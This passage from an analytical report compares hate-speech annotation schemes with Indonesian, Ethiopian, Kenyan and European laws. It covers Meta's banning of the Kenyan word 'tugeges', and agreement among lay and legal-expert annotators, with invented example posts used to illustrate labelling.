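| Target: the group under attack | Gender (including sexual identity), ethnicity, religion, race, disability |
| Type: the method of abuse | Insult, threat, presumed association, alleged inferiority |
| Nature: the style of the language | Aggressive, offensive, ironic, stereotypical |

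"Presumed association" means linking a protected characteristic with something bad. If "from across the river" refers to an ethnic group, "Traders from across the river always cheat you" would have the labels ethnicity, presumed association and stereotypical. "Parasites" would count as an insult, under the offensive language category.

Adding sexual identity to the law's list noticeably changed the labels. Ibrahim and colleagues publish separate results for seven target groups, including gay people. The percentages for gay people are consistent with a total of 77 labels for type of abuse. Threats made up 21% of these, compared with 14% for women. Under the law's own list, annotators would have had to treat the posts attacking gay people as harmless unless they also attacked a listed characteristic.

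The scheme is broader than the law in other ways too. A sexist joke can count as hate speech under the scheme's ironic label, but probably not every such joke "deliberately promotes" hatred or discrimination. The scheme also has no label for the legal exemptions, so the labels alone could not distinguish a legally protected sermon from a hateful post with the same words.

### The Ethiopian word list and the agreement scores

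To find posts, the team compiled 2,058 words and phrases in the four languages. It took them from existing lists, interviews with 14 prominent Ethiopian women, and a roundtable with 21 people from civil society, UN agencies and women's rights groups. Some partners in Ethiopia who saw the draft list couldn't understand why it included words that are harmless in themselves. The team explained that the words were only for collecting posts, and that annotators would decide which posts were hateful.

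Gender accounted for 49.4% of the terms on the list and ethnicity for 9.1%. But 44.5% of the posts that annotators marked as hateful targeted ethnicity, and 30.2% targeted gender. The most frequent individual targets were women and girls (21%), Oromos (19.1%) and Amharas (16.7%). Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of search terms may explain why women came first. As with the Burmese posts, these percentages describe only a sample collected by keyword.

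The sample contained 7,005 posts from X, Telegram and Facebook. In English and Amharic, one annotator labelled every post and others relabelled about 10% of them. Tigrigna and Afaan Oromo had one annotator each.

| Language | Annotators compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| English | Two | 0.46 |
| Amharic | Three pairs | 0.38, 0.46 and 0.32 |
| Amharic | All three together | 0.39 |
| Tigrigna | None | Not measured |
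| Afaan Oromo | None | Not measured |

Ibrahim and colleagues call this fair to moderate agreement. They don't report separate scores for whether a post is hateful and for the finer labels, so readers can't tell whether annotators disagreed about the legal definition or about details such as irony. They also don't report how many of the relabelled posts were hateful, so it's hard to judge whether the prevalence effect lowered the scores.

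The team considered an agreement score unnecessary for Tigrigna and Afaan Oromo because the same two annotators had shown their competence on the Amharic posts. The Amharic results are poor support for this decision. If the annotators appear in the order in which the team describes them, these two had the lowest kappa of any pair, 0.32. Competence in one language also doesn't show that someone will interpret insults in another as other speakers do, and testing that would have required a second annotator for each language.

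The two countries' guidelines and laws would give different labels to these four invented posts. In the first, the traders are an ethnic group.

| Post | Indonesian guideline | Article 28(2) after the 2025 ruling | Ethiopian proclamation | Ethiopian scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The traders from across the river are parasites." | Yes, moderate | Only if there is a real risk of harm | Yes, if it deliberately promotes hatred | Yes, ethnicity |
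| "The mayor is a crook." | Yes, weak | No | No | No |
| "The ruling party's members are henchmen." | Yes, moderate | No | No | No |
| "Drive gay people out of the village." | Yes, probably strong | No | No | Yes, gender |

### How officials have used these laws

The main objection to both guidelines is that a state can turn its definition of hate speech against critics, or leave out groups it dislikes. There is good evidence of the first problem in Indonesia. *Analisis Hukum dan Kebijakan Pascaputusan Mahkamah Konstitusi* (2025), by AJI, an alliance of independent journalists, describes the conviction of a reporter, Sadli, under Article 28(2) and the defamation article. Sadli had written about a road project under a headline joking that someone had conjured a five-way junction into a four-way one. The head of the district brought the complaint, and the judges found that the story had stirred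 up hatred in the community. AJI also describes the similar case of Diananta Putra Sumedi, the editor of a local news site, whom a court jailed for three and a half months.

Eleven law students complained to Indonesia's Constitutional Court that groups with no link to ethnicity, religion or any other listed ground had used the phrase "certain communities" against people who criticised them. The court's *Object Lost, Petition on ITE Law Cannot be Accepted* (2025) reports that the judges did not rule on the complaint, because they had already changed the article in Tangkilisan's case.

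More recently, three people who wrote a book questioning former president Joko Widodo's university degree said that Jakarta police had named them as suspects under several provisions, including Article 28(2). The Indonesian Constitutional Court's *Putusan Nomor 50/PUU-XXIV/2026* (2026) records their account. The Court found their petition inadmissible because the request was unclear, according to VOI's *MK Rejects Roy Suryo et al's Petition*, so it did not rule on whether the police had misused the law. Some of the other provisions concern defamation and don't require an attack on a group, but a dispute about a degree has no obvious connection to any of the nine grounds in Article 28(2).

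Human rights groups see these cases as part of a wider pattern. Officials, companies and religious groups have used criminal defamation cases for decades (Human Rights Watch, *Indonesian Court Restricts Criminal Defamation Lawsuits*, 2025). Usman Hamid, director of Amnesty International Indonesia, said after the 2025 ruling that the authorities still often used the hate speech and blasphemy articles against peaceful expression (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *Calls grow for further reform of cyberlaw after much-lauded ruling on defamation*, 2025).

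The government also uses the term "hate speech" loosely. In March 2026, the deputy law minister defended new offences of insulting state institutions. The Indonesian Constitutional Court's *Govt Distinguishes Criticism Against Public Policy vs. Insult* (2026) summarises the argument that these offences protect the institutions from damage by "baseless hate speech or slander". A state institution has no religion or ethnicity, so this use of the term is much closer to the fifth category in the police guideline than to Article 28(2).

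There is less evidence from Ethiopia, at least for the definition that Ibrahim and colleagues used. In its *Analysis of Ethiopia's Hate Speech and Disinformation Prevention and Suppression Proclamation No.1185/2020* (2020), CIPESA, a digital rights organisation in Uganda, cites the arrest of the journalist Yayesew Shimelis in April 2020. The charge was under Article 5 of the proclamation, on disinformation, not the article on hate speech. In *Hate speech and disinformation law must not be used to suppress criticism of the government*, ARTICLE 19 also objects to the law's text and its misuse against critics. The exemption for political critique applies to both offences, but it protects people only if police and prosecutors respect it.

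Both laws have the second problem, the omission of disfavoured groups. Neither protects people on the basis of sexual orientation, and Ethiopia's criminal code punishes homosexual acts. The Indonesian guideline does include sexual orientation, but it gives "homosexual" and "lesbian" as examples of a "deviant" orientation. An annotator who reads this might hesitate to mark a post as hate speech if it calls gay people deviant.

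A classifier can make both problems worse because it applies the same definition to far more posts than the police could read. Ibrohim and Budi found that words typical of the hate speech label included *antek* ("henchman") and *komunis* ("communist"), which they describe as hate words related to Indonesian politics. Police using their classifier to set priorities might therefore receive many political insults. The low ranking of attacks on individuals would limit this effect if the classifier predicted levels correctly.

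### Why a team might still follow the law

The case for matching a detector's definition to the law is strong if police or courts are going to use it. Meta's and the UN's definitions would be too broad for this purpose, because both cover insults that Indonesian and Ethiopian law may allow. A definition narrower than the law would miss victims whom the law protects.

A statute also has the advantage that people can read and challenge it. Tangkilisan challenged particular words in Article 28(2), and the Constitutional Court replaced them. The public has no comparable way to challenge what police staff told two researchers in a focus group, even though Ibrohim and Budi published the resulting guideline. In Sadli's case, the source of the definition could have changed the label. Read literally, Article 28(2) did not cover a story about a road junction, so annotators who applied its text strictly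 would have labelled the story harmless. Annotators who followed the police guideline could have labelled it slander, and therefore hate speech.

This reply has limits. A legal challenge can take years and can fail. According to the Constitutional Court's 2026 decision on the book about Widodo's degree, the Court rejected an earlier challenge in a 2022 case, finding that Article 28(2) did not create legal uncertainty. People continued to face prosecution in the meantime. Parliament can also undo a successful challenge. Butt notes that the new Criminal Code brings back offences that the Court had struck down, including insulting the president. In a country where courts are not independent, the right to challenge a law may offer little protection.

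The argument for matching the law also applies only when the detector has a legal purpose. Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to study which groups people attack online, and adding sexual identity served that purpose better than following the statute strictly would have. For the same reason, Ethiopian prosecutors should not use the labels without changes.

Both schemes make such changes fairly easy because annotators recorded why each post was hateful. Someone using the Indonesian dataset can reclassify the 3,740 tweets in the "other" category as not hate speech, which leaves 1,821 that mention at least one group trait. This doesn't restore the disputed tweets that Ibrohim and Budi discarded, and someone would still have to check the 1,821 against the current law. A team using the Ethiopian scheme can record attacks on gay people separately from attacks on women, then include the attacks on gay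 people in research and leave them out when it needs labels that match the proclamation.

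## Kenya: a word Meta banned as an ethnic slur

To ban a word as a slur, a platform has to decide what the word means and whom it attacks. From January 2024 to July 2025, Meta treated the Kikuyu word "tugeges" as an ethnic slur based on a two-word translation. Kenya's hate speech regulator had decided not to ban the word, and many Kenyans used it for anyone who followed a politician blindly.

### A comment about a politician's supporters

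*Kagege* describes a person so confused that they gape at the world. Its plural is *tugege*, and "tugeges" adds an English plural ending. During the 2022 general election, people widely used the word for Kikuyu voters who they thought hadn't considered the consequences of their vote. The Kikuyu are Kenya's largest ethnic group. Rigathi Gachagua, who is Kikuyu, was elected deputy president that year as the running mate of William Ruto, who is Kalenjin.

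Kenyan politicians often seek votes along ethnic lines, and the violence after the December 2007 election killed about 1,200 people. Meta therefore had good reason to watch for ethnic insults. In January 2024, it added the word to its slur list for Swahili markets, defining it as "retarded Kikuyu".

The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* recounts a dispute that began in February 2025. Gachagua had backed Raila Odinga, a former prime minister from the Luo ethnic group, for African Union chairperson. A Facebook user posted that Gachagua only wanted to be more popular with Luo voters. Another user dismissed this explanation as one for "tugeges", meaning Gachagua's supporters, and argued that the endorsement was aimed at an audience outside Kenya.

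Meta's software found the word, removed the comment and put a strike on the user's account. The user appealed, but a human moderator upheld the removal. The user then appealed again, to the Oversight Board, which announced in June 2025 that it would hear the case. When the Board asked why the word was on the list, Meta reviewed the word again and took it off in July. It restored the comment on 23 July, five months after the user wrote it. The Board formally overturned the removal on 9 December 2025.

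Meta never removed the post that started the exchange. The post's caption suggested that Luo people are gullible and would vote for anyone who helped Odinga, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2025). The caption is arguably closer to what Meta's policy prohibits than the comment is, because it insults the intelligence of an ethnic group. But it didn't use the word "tugeges", and the Board did not rule on the post.

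### How Meta lists a word

Meta bans slurs worldwide but lists them by market. In an earlier case, it told the Oversight Board that a market is a combination of countries and languages or dialects. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) sets out the procedure. A regional team studies how people use the word locally and collects at least 50 posts that contain it. Policy staff then check the evidence against Meta's definition of a slur.

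Moderators can leave up a listed word if the user means something else by it, or if one of the policy's usual exceptions applies, such as when the user is condemning a slur. If moderators lack context, Meta tells them to lean towards removal.

This procedure was a poor fit for the Kenyan comment. "Tugeges" is a Kikuyu word on a list for Swahili markets, and the comment was mostly in English. Meta assigns posts to moderators mainly by language, so the moderator who handled the appeal may not have known any Kikuyu. A moderator who knew none would have had to rely on Meta's translation, which treated the word as an attack on Kikuyus and gave no political meaning.

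The translation mattered even more because removal was automated. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely less on software and more on user reports to find hateful conduct, except in countries in crisis. It had not formally designated Kenya a crisis under its emergency protocol, but it kept removing listed slurs there automatically because campaigning for the 2027 election had already begun. It plans to continue until that election and then decide whether to stop.

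Audits are supposed to catch words whose meaning has changed. In its 2022 explanation, Meta described an annual audit, but in the Kenyan case it told the Board that the frequency depends on its resources. "Tugeges" was on the list for about 18 months, so an annual audit should have covered it at least once. Either Meta didn't audit the Swahili lists in that time, or it did and kept the word.

Meta had made a similar mistake in Turkey. According to the Oversight Board, it removed posts from three accounts because they contained "İngiliz uşağı" ("servant of the British"), then decided that the phrase should not have been on its lists. Users had viewed the posts more than 1.1 million times before Meta removed them.

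### Why the Board reversed the removal

A word counts as a slur under Meta's policy only if it "inherently" creates a climate of exclusion and intimidation for people with a protected characteristic. The Board's decision depends largely on the word "inherently". Meta can let software remove a word that meets this standard because the word is an attack in almost any sentence. If a word is an attack only in some sentences, a person has to read the sentence to judge how it is used.

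Experts told the Board that "tugeges" could still be an ethnic insult in some circumstances. But in recent years people had also begun using it for voters of any ethnicity who don't question their political loyalties, and other Kenyan languages have similar words. The Board concluded that the word did not inherently exclude or intimidate Kikuyus. In this comment, the user was criticising a group of voters in an argument about the African Union.

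The Board accepted that the word might have qualified as a slur in 2022. It no longer did by February 2025, and arguably not in January 2024 either. Meta may therefore have banned the word because of how people had used it in an election 17 months earlier.

The Board also assessed the removal against international standards on free expression. It found that Meta's rule on slurs was clear enough and that protecting people's rights was a legitimate aim. The removal failed to meet the standards only because it was unnecessary. The mistake was in one entry on the list, and the moderator and the software had both followed their instructions.

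Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) describes the politician's supporters as Kikuyu, as did the Board when it announced the case. If most of a politician's supporters come from one ethnic group, an insult to them can be a disguised insult to the group. The Board replied that many people use the word without hateful intent even where political loyalty and ethnicity are connected. Although this doesn't prove that this user had no hateful intent, it is a good reason not to ban the word automatically, since such a ban is justified only if nearly every use is hateful.

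Meta removed the word from the list for a slightly different reason. It had found that people now also used "tugeges" against politicians because of their political role, while the Board's argument was about voters, the people insulted in the comment.

Removing a word from the list does not make every use of it acceptable. Meta's general policy still applies, as these invented posts show:

| Post | While the word was listed | After Meta removed it from the list |
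|---|---|---|
| "Only tugeges believe the governor's budget." | Removed | Allowed |
| "Kikuyus are tugeges." | Removed | Tier 2 insult about intelligence |
| "Tugeges should leave our town." | Removed | Tier 2 call for exclusion if it means Kikuyus; otherwise probably allowed |

Meta also has an intermediate option, which it used for "murzyn", a Polish word for Black people that some consider offensive. The Board had asked Meta to add the word to its slur list, but Meta classified it as a proxy instead, so an attack on people described by that word counts as an attack on Black people. Had Meta treated "tugeges" as a proxy for Kikuyus in 2022, it could have removed the third post and left up the first. That classification would not have captured the insult in the word itself and would have become wrong as the word's meaning broadened, but the mistake would have done less harm.

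### What Meta has changed

The Board made one new recommendation, that Meta give users a chance to correct a post that may break the hateful conduct policy. The Board based this on an earlier proposal to alert users promptly when a word might break the rules. Meta replied in February 2026 that its existing tools already did this and that it would provide no further updates.

Those tools are weak substitutes. One lets users erase a first strike by completing a short course on the rules. Between January and April 2025, more than 7.1 million eligible Facebook users opened the notice about their violation, and over 80% of those who started the course finished it. But users take the course after Meta has removed their post, and it would have taught the Kenyan user about a rule the comment hadn't broken. The other tool tells some users that someone has reported their comment as hurtful and lets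 them delete it, but it is on Instagram, and the Kenyan comment was on Facebook.

The Board also repeated an earlier recommendation that Meta consult affected groups and civil society when it audits its slur lists, which would deal more directly with what went wrong. Meta had agreed to this in June 2025 and promised to involve outside partners before finalising significant changes. In March 2026 it reported that it had asked partners in high-risk countries for words to add, and that it would keep consulting them about contested words in the coming months. Kenyan users needed the consultation about contested words, because the problem was a word that should have been removed from the list. In August 2026, Meta's public explanation of its slur lists still had the text from August 2022.

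### What Kenyan law prohibits

Kenya had no law defining hate speech at the time of the 2007 election. Parliament passed the *National Cohesion and Integration Act* in 2008 and set up the National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC) to enforce it and reduce ethnic tension. According to NCIC's *Kenya's National Action Plan Against Hate Speech*, content is hate speech only if it is threatening, abusive or insulting and the speaker intends to stir up ethnic hatred. The hatred must concern a group defined by colour, race, nationality, or ethnic or national origins, so the definition does not protect people as supporters of a politician.

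The requirement of intent is less strict than this summary suggests. *Kenyan Authorities in the Dock Over Hate Speech* describes section 13 of the Act as covering words "liable to stir up ethnic hatred", which could include words whose speaker did not intend to stir up hatred. ARTICLE 19 recommended amending the section to require an intention to promote hatred and an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence. Section 62 covers speech intended to incite contempt, hatred, hostility, violence or discrimination on the basis of ethnicity or race. Penalties under the Act include up to three years in prison and a fine of up to one million shillings.

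A court applying these provisions to the Facebook comment would have to decide whether the user was talking about Kikuyus as a people. If not, neither section should apply. If the user wanted readers to despise Kikuyus, section 62 would be the closer match, because it mentions contempt.

### The commission's list and its view of "tugeges"

Before the 2022 election, NCIC also published a lexicon of hate speech terms in English, Swahili, Kikuyu, Kalenjin and other languages, based on an online survey of 523 people and focus groups with 187. The researchers wanted to know how both the people who used each term and the communities it targeted understood it. NCIC cautioned that the list was incomplete, that neutral words could become hateful, and that listed words could appear in innocent contexts. It still planned to name people who used the terms on a "wall of shame", which makes little sense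 for people who used them innocently.

"Tugeges" was not on the list. In September 2023 NCIC denied rumours that it planned to ban the word. In June 2024, five months after Meta's ban, NCIC asked people to stop using it for those who supported a different political side, because it "demeans and dehumanizes people", but still didn't classify it as hate speech. An annotator who can choose only "hate speech" or "not hate speech" can't record that a word is discouraged but not prohibited.

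Although NCIC showed restraint about one word, Kenyan authorities don't always separate political insults from ethnic hatred. In *Use of “hate speech” laws and monitoring of politicians on social media*, ARTICLE 19 objected to the use of section 13 after police arrested two members of parliament for statements said to have insulted the president. More recently, allAfrica's *Digital Posts Carry Same Legal Consequences As Public Speeches, NCIC Warns* (2026) reported NCIC's concern about rising ethnic incitement before the 2027 election. According to allAfrica's *NCIC-Led Alliance Launches Coordinated Crackdown On Hate Speech Ahead of 2027 Polls* (2026), NCIC and other state agencies announced a joint crackdown in August, hours after the arrest of John Kaguchia, a member of parliament, over a video with remarks about President Ruto's supporters.

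A team building a detector for Kenyan police would therefore be unwise to use arrests as evidence of what counts as hate speech. Kenya's National Coalition on Freedom of Expression and Content Moderation has asked for clearer definitions in a bill that would replace or revise the current framework, according to KICTANet's *FeCoMo Proposes Amendments to NCIC Bill for Safer Digital Kenya*.

### Where the submissions disagreed

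The Board received four public comments on the case, two from sub-Saharan Africa and two from Central and South Asia. The Kenyan coalition told the Board that Kikuyu words are common in political debate and that Meta endangers free expression when it can't distinguish hate speech from commentary. The Global Initiative on Tech and Human Rights, a Kenyan non-profit, read the user's comment as satire about gullible political followers.

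The Legal Journal on Technology's *Public Comment* is less consistent. It calls Meta's translation an extreme misinterpretation that could itself provoke violence. But it also describes "tugeges" as a derogatory term specifically targeting Kikuyus and an "ethnic dog-whistle" whose online use rises with street unrest.

The second claim would be a serious objection to the Board's decision if it were well supported. As evidence, the journal cites 206 incidents of political violence and demonstrations in the year after the 2022 vote, and says that insults such as "tugeges" accompanied many of them. The source it links for the incidents is dated 9 August 2022, the day of the vote, so it can't cover the following year. Even a correct count would not show that the word contributed to the violence, since people use more political insults of every kind when politics is tense.

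The journal makes a stronger point when it cites a test by the campaign group Global Witness, which found shortly before the 2022 election that Facebook had failed to detect hate speech in English and Swahili advertisements that called for violence. A longer slur list might not have helped, because people can call for violence without using a slur.

### One word with three meanings

Meta, NCIC and many Kenyan speakers agreed that "tugeges" was uncomplimentary. They disagreed about its target and about what should follow:

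| Reader | Whom the word insults | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, January 2024 | Kikuyus, because of their ethnicity | Remove it automatically |
| NCIC, June 2024 | People who support a particular political side | Ask people to stop using it |
| Many speakers by 2025, according to the Board's experts | Anyone who is blindly loyal to a politician | Treat it as political criticism |

Meta's translation had some basis, since people had used the word for Kikuyu voters in 2022, but Meta treated that one use, from one election, as the word's meaning. A better general definition of hate speech would not have prevented this, because Meta's policy already distinguished between ethnicity and politics. Moderators couldn't apply that distinction when the list defined the word as ethnic.

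Checking for agreement would not have exposed the mistake. Meta's software and the human moderator reached the same verdict, but both used the same list, and annotators given the same translation would probably have agreed too.

An annotation team can reduce this risk by recording more than one meaning for each word, with example posts, a date and the group each meaning targets. It should ask both the people who use a word and the people it describes, as NCIC's researchers did, and it needs to repeat the work before an election. In the Oversight Board's *The Most Important Thing* (2026), Rachel Olpengs, the coalition's lead coordinator, predicts that other words will take on new meanings during the 2027 campaign. Her colleague Angela Minayo wants platforms to send some political speech to a human reviewer before removing it, which would help only if the reviewer knows how the word is currently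 used.

Kenyan researchers have also labelled whole posts by the kind of hatred they express. Ombui and colleagues (2021) did this for about 51,000 tweets, using a scheme based on the psychologist Robert Sternberg's duplex theory of hate, which includes distance from the target, passion such as anger or fear, and lasting contempt. This scheme could separate a joke about "tugeges" and the governor's budget from a demand that "tugeges" leave town. But people can feel contempt for a politician's supporters as well as for an ethnic group, so annotators would still need to know whom the writer meant.

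## How far legal experts agree when they label posts

The lawyers in Yangon who reviewed the Burmese guideline never labelled a post with it. Legal training does not guarantee that annotators will agree when a project follows a statute, even though lawyers know what words such as "incite" mean in court. In one study, three people with legal or criminological training agreed only moderately when they applied Italian and UK law, and about as poorly as ordinary internet users when they applied Greek law. German prosecutors have agreed much more closely, and lay annotators have agreed more often when they answered several small questions instead of one large one.

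### Lay annotators with and without a definition

For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues collected German tweets about the European refugee crisis, using hashtags such as #RefugeesNotWelcome. Six researchers first labelled several hundred of the tweets themselves, with two people labelling each one. They knew the definitions used in earlier research, but their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38).

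The team then asked 56 internet users to judge 20 tweets. Twenty-five of them, chosen at random, saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start of the survey and again above every tweet. The rule banned promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, because of characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. The other 31 users saw no definition.

| | Saw Twitter's rule | Saw no definition |
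|---|---|---|
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Tweets they would ban | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness, from 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant. People who saw no definition would have left up many of the tweets they considered hate speech. Those who saw the rule gave the same answer to both questions in all but 18 of 500 cases, which suggests that they had adjusted their own opinion about banning to fit the rule.

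The rule did not make people more consistent with each other. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for both groups on all three questions, and it was not reliably higher in the group with the rule. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 if some uncertainty does no harm. The short definition in Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues' later experiment was just as ineffective.

The two groups still ranked the tweets similarly, with a strong correlation (0.895) between the share of people in each group who called a tweet hate speech. An average over 25 people can be stable even if any two of them often disagree, but a project with two annotators per language can't rely on such an average.

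### One hundred tweets under three laws

For *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre and colleagues gave three annotators whole statutes instead of a short definition. One annotator was a doctoral candidate in criminal law, one was a master's student in criminology, and one had a master's degree in European law. All three judged the same 100 English tweets from a dataset of hate against immigrants and women. Crowd workers had already marked these tweets as hateful. The experts decided whether each tweet was prosecutable hate speech under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom, reading the Greek and Italian laws in English translation.

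The task took the experts about ten hours, three spent reading and summarising the laws and seven judging the tweets. They often had to look up hashtags, abbreviations and slang in the tweets. They also had to study other legislation before they felt able to judge responsibly.

| | Greek law | Italian law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa for the three pairs | 0.12, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.31, 0.37, 0.59 | 0.30, 0.39, 0.61 |
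| Average kappa | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Tweets all three thought prosecutable | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Tweets two thought prosecutable | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| Tweets one thought prosecutable | 32 | 17 | 22 |
| Tweets nobody thought prosecutable | 48 | 58 | 59 |

At least one of the three experts considered 52 of the tweets prosecutable under Greek law, but all three considered only 4 of them prosecutable. When one expert called a tweet prosecutable, another expert picked at random had done the same 37% of the time under Greek law, 57% under Italian law and 51% under UK law.

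The prevalence effect cannot explain why the Greek score is so much lower than the Italian one. The experts gave 76 "prosecutable" labels out of 300 under each law, so the labels were equally unbalanced.

Korre and colleagues kept the disagreements in the dataset. They called a tweet "likely prosecutable" if two of the three experts considered it prosecutable and "unlikely prosecutable" if only one did. The names are misleading because the labels record only how the experts voted, not how likely a prosecutor is to bring charges.

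### Why the experts disagreed

One of the tweets read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought a call for deportation did not necessarily have a racial motive. The third considered when the user had posted it, the political climate and the allusion to a wall on the US-Mexico border, and judged it prosecutable. Korre and colleagues don't think either side was wrong, because the instructions did not specify whether annotators should use such background knowledge. A project can fix this by adding one sentence to its guideline.

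Incitement caused more trouble. According to Korre and colleagues, the experts' main criterion was whether a tweet incited violence against people because of a trait such as race or religion, and this was hard to judge from the text alone. None of the three laws is limited to violence, though:

| Law | Groups it names | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability | Publicly inciting violence or hatred in a way that endangers public order and the target's life, physical integrity and freedom |
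| Italian | Race, ethnicity, nationality, religion | Spreading ideas of racial superiority or hatred; instigating discrimination or violence |
| UK | Mainly race and religion | Threatening, abusive or insulting words meant or likely to stir up racial hatred; threatening words meant to stir up religious hatred |

An expert who looked for a call to violence would therefore have used a stricter test than one who looked for hatred. The Greek provision also requires danger to public order and to the people attacked, and an expert can tell almost nothing about either from a single tweet. This may be why agreement was lowest under Greek law.

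The laws' lists of protected groups probably caused disagreement too, since many posts in the source dataset attack women. Korre and colleagues note that Italian law doesn't cover gender, and that tweets outside its scope might be punishable in Greece or the UK. But the Greek law lists gender identity but not sex, and the UK provisions are mostly about race and religion. One expert could have read "gender identity" as covering women while another did not. The published results don't separate tweets about women from tweets about immigrants, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

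The experiment is too small to rank the laws precisely. With 100 tweets, the kappa for each pair of annotators has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the difference between Italy and the UK could be due to chance. With only three annotators, one person can also have a large effect on the average. Under every law, the other two experts agreed with each other more than either did with the doctoral candidate in criminal law. A majority vote could therefore have overruled the person with the most relevant training.

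The tweets were also in English, and at least some were about American politics. A Greek lawyer judging Greek posts under Greek law would know far more about the context and might agree with colleagues more often. The low scores are good evidence that legal training and the text of a statute are not enough by themselves to produce agreement, but weaker evidence about lawyers working in their own language and legal system.

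### Law students and prosecutors

Canadian law students scored higher on an easier task. For *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) recruited ten students, who were on average two years into their degrees and were supervised by a law professor. The students compared English posts with eleven definitions: two sections of Canada's Criminal Code, four provincial or territorial human rights codes and the policies of five platforms. At least three students read each post and answered "violates", "does not violate" or "unclear". A post counted as a violation if it met any of the eleven definitions.

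In the first round, the majority found violations in only 22 of 488 posts (4.5%) and labelled another 28 unclear. Luo and colleagues call the alpha of 0.623 relatively high, but it is below both of Krippendorff's minimums. Most of the posts came from a collection of toxic news comments, and many were probably easy to judge as legal. Korre and colleagues' experts saw only tweets that other people had already found hateful.

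The question was also broader than the number of definitions suggests. Nine of the eleven definitions described behaviour so similar that Luo and colleagues treated them as one in the second round. If two students thought a post broke different rules, they still agreed that it was a violation. The team recorded every rule that any student named for a post, so nobody measured agreement on which rules it broke.

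Legal labels can differ sharply from those in ordinary datasets. Earlier annotators had marked 9 of 20 posts from a collection of implicit hate speech as hateful, but the law students found no violation in any of them. In one post, the writer asked how anyone could give a loan to a person "who can be deported at will". The students treated this as prejudice against immigrants but not as hate speech in the legal sense. Legal labelling did not always flag fewer posts, however. In a sample of 20 posts from another dataset, the students found 10 violations, while earlier annotators had marked 8 posts as hateful.

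The "unclear" label was useful because it let the students avoid guessing about posts that needed more context. The majority vote is harder to defend, because Luo and colleagues wanted it to imitate a court decision, and a Canadian criminal jury has to be unanimous.

The best evidence that legal experts can agree comes from prosecutors who apply one law every day. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, asked prosecutors at a German cybercrime centre to judge 156 posts under Section 130, the country's law on incitement to hatred. Volunteers had invented the posts, because the prosecutors would have had to investigate any real punishable ones. Agreement among the prosecutors, measured by kappa, was high, while lay annotators who received only the text of Section 130 agreed very little.

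In *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance*, Kums, Meyer and colleagues (2025) had six prosecutors label 351 comments. The prosecutors came from another German office that handles reported hate comments daily. Kums and colleagues describe the prosecutors as unanimous, but they give no agreement score and don't explain whether each prosecutor read every comment alone. Agreement was also easier to reach than it would have been for individual offences, because the team had combined similar offences into three classes: banned symbols and propaganda, incitement and threats to public peace, and insult or defamation. A fourth class was for legal comments.

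The slogan "Foreigners/Turks/Muslims out!" can be compared with the tweet about deportation. The prosecutors considered the slogan legal when it appeared by itself, because free expression generally protects calls for deportation that have no further incitement. Prosecutors who see such slogans every week can settle on a convention for them, whereas Korre and colleagues' experts had to work one out themselves under three laws at once.

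Some of this experience can be taught. After a workshop with the prosecutors, two groups of three trained annotators, all students or academic staff, labelled another 839 comments. Their Fleiss' kappas before discussion were 0.608 and 0.811. If the scores follow the order of the groups, the higher one belongs to the group with the simpler material, since recognising a Nazi slogan is much easier than deciding when hostility becomes incitement. That group marked 125 comments as banned symbols or propaganda and 39 as incitement or insult, while the other marked 16 and 240 respectively.

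Agreement among prosecutors is still only limited evidence that their labels are good. Colleagues in one office may share habits that a court would reject. In Indonesia, courts have convicted journalists under the hate speech article, so even consistent prosecutors might not produce good labels. Most teams working on a low-resource language also could not recruit six specialists.

### Turning a law into smaller questions

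Zufall and colleagues wanted people without legal training to produce labels close to those of prosecutors. They started from the European Union's Framework Decision of 2008, which requires member states to punish public incitement to hatred or violence against certain groups, and rewrote it as a decision tree:

1. Does the post refer to a group of people, or to a person as a member of a group? If not, it isn't punishable.
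2. Is the group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin? If not, it isn't punishable.
3. Does the post incite hatred or violence against that group? If it does either, it is punishable.

The Framework Decision doesn't define incitement, so the team took definitions from German court rulings. To incite hatred, a post must be intended to create or intensify a hostile attitude towards the group, and be capable of doing so. Rejection or contempt alone isn't enough. Inciting violence includes urging people to drive a group out by force. General references to "foreigners" or "refugees" don't meet the test in the second question, because they don't identify a nationality or ethnic group.

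On the invented posts, lay annotators who used a scheme of this kind agreed more with each other and with the prosecutors than those who had only the statute did. Zufall and colleagues then had two paid lay annotators apply the EU version to 1,000 German posts, most of them real. A lawyer labelled 101 of those posts with the same scheme.

| Question | Kappa between the two lay annotators | Kappas between each of them and the lawyer |
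|---|---|---|
| Is there a target group of any relevant kind? | 0.53 | 0.52, 0.70 |
| Does the post incite violence? | 0.56 | 0.64, 0.74 |
| Does the post incite hatred? | 0.11 | 0.39, 0.00 |
| Does it do either? | 0.56 | 0.69, 0.52 |
| Is it punishable? | 0.33 | 0.43, 0.37 |

In the last row, a post counted as punishable if the earlier answers had identified a protected group and incitement. Nobody made a separate judgment about the verdict, so all the disagreement about it came from those answers. The last row therefore doesn't support Zufall and colleagues' conclusion that people agree on the facts, meaning the group and the conduct, and disagree on the interpretation.

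The verdict has a lower kappa partly because it requires two things at once. Disagreement about either can change it, and fewer posts qualify, which also brings in the prevalence effect. An invented set of 100 posts shows how this works:

| | Both annotators say yes | Only A | Only B | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.58 |
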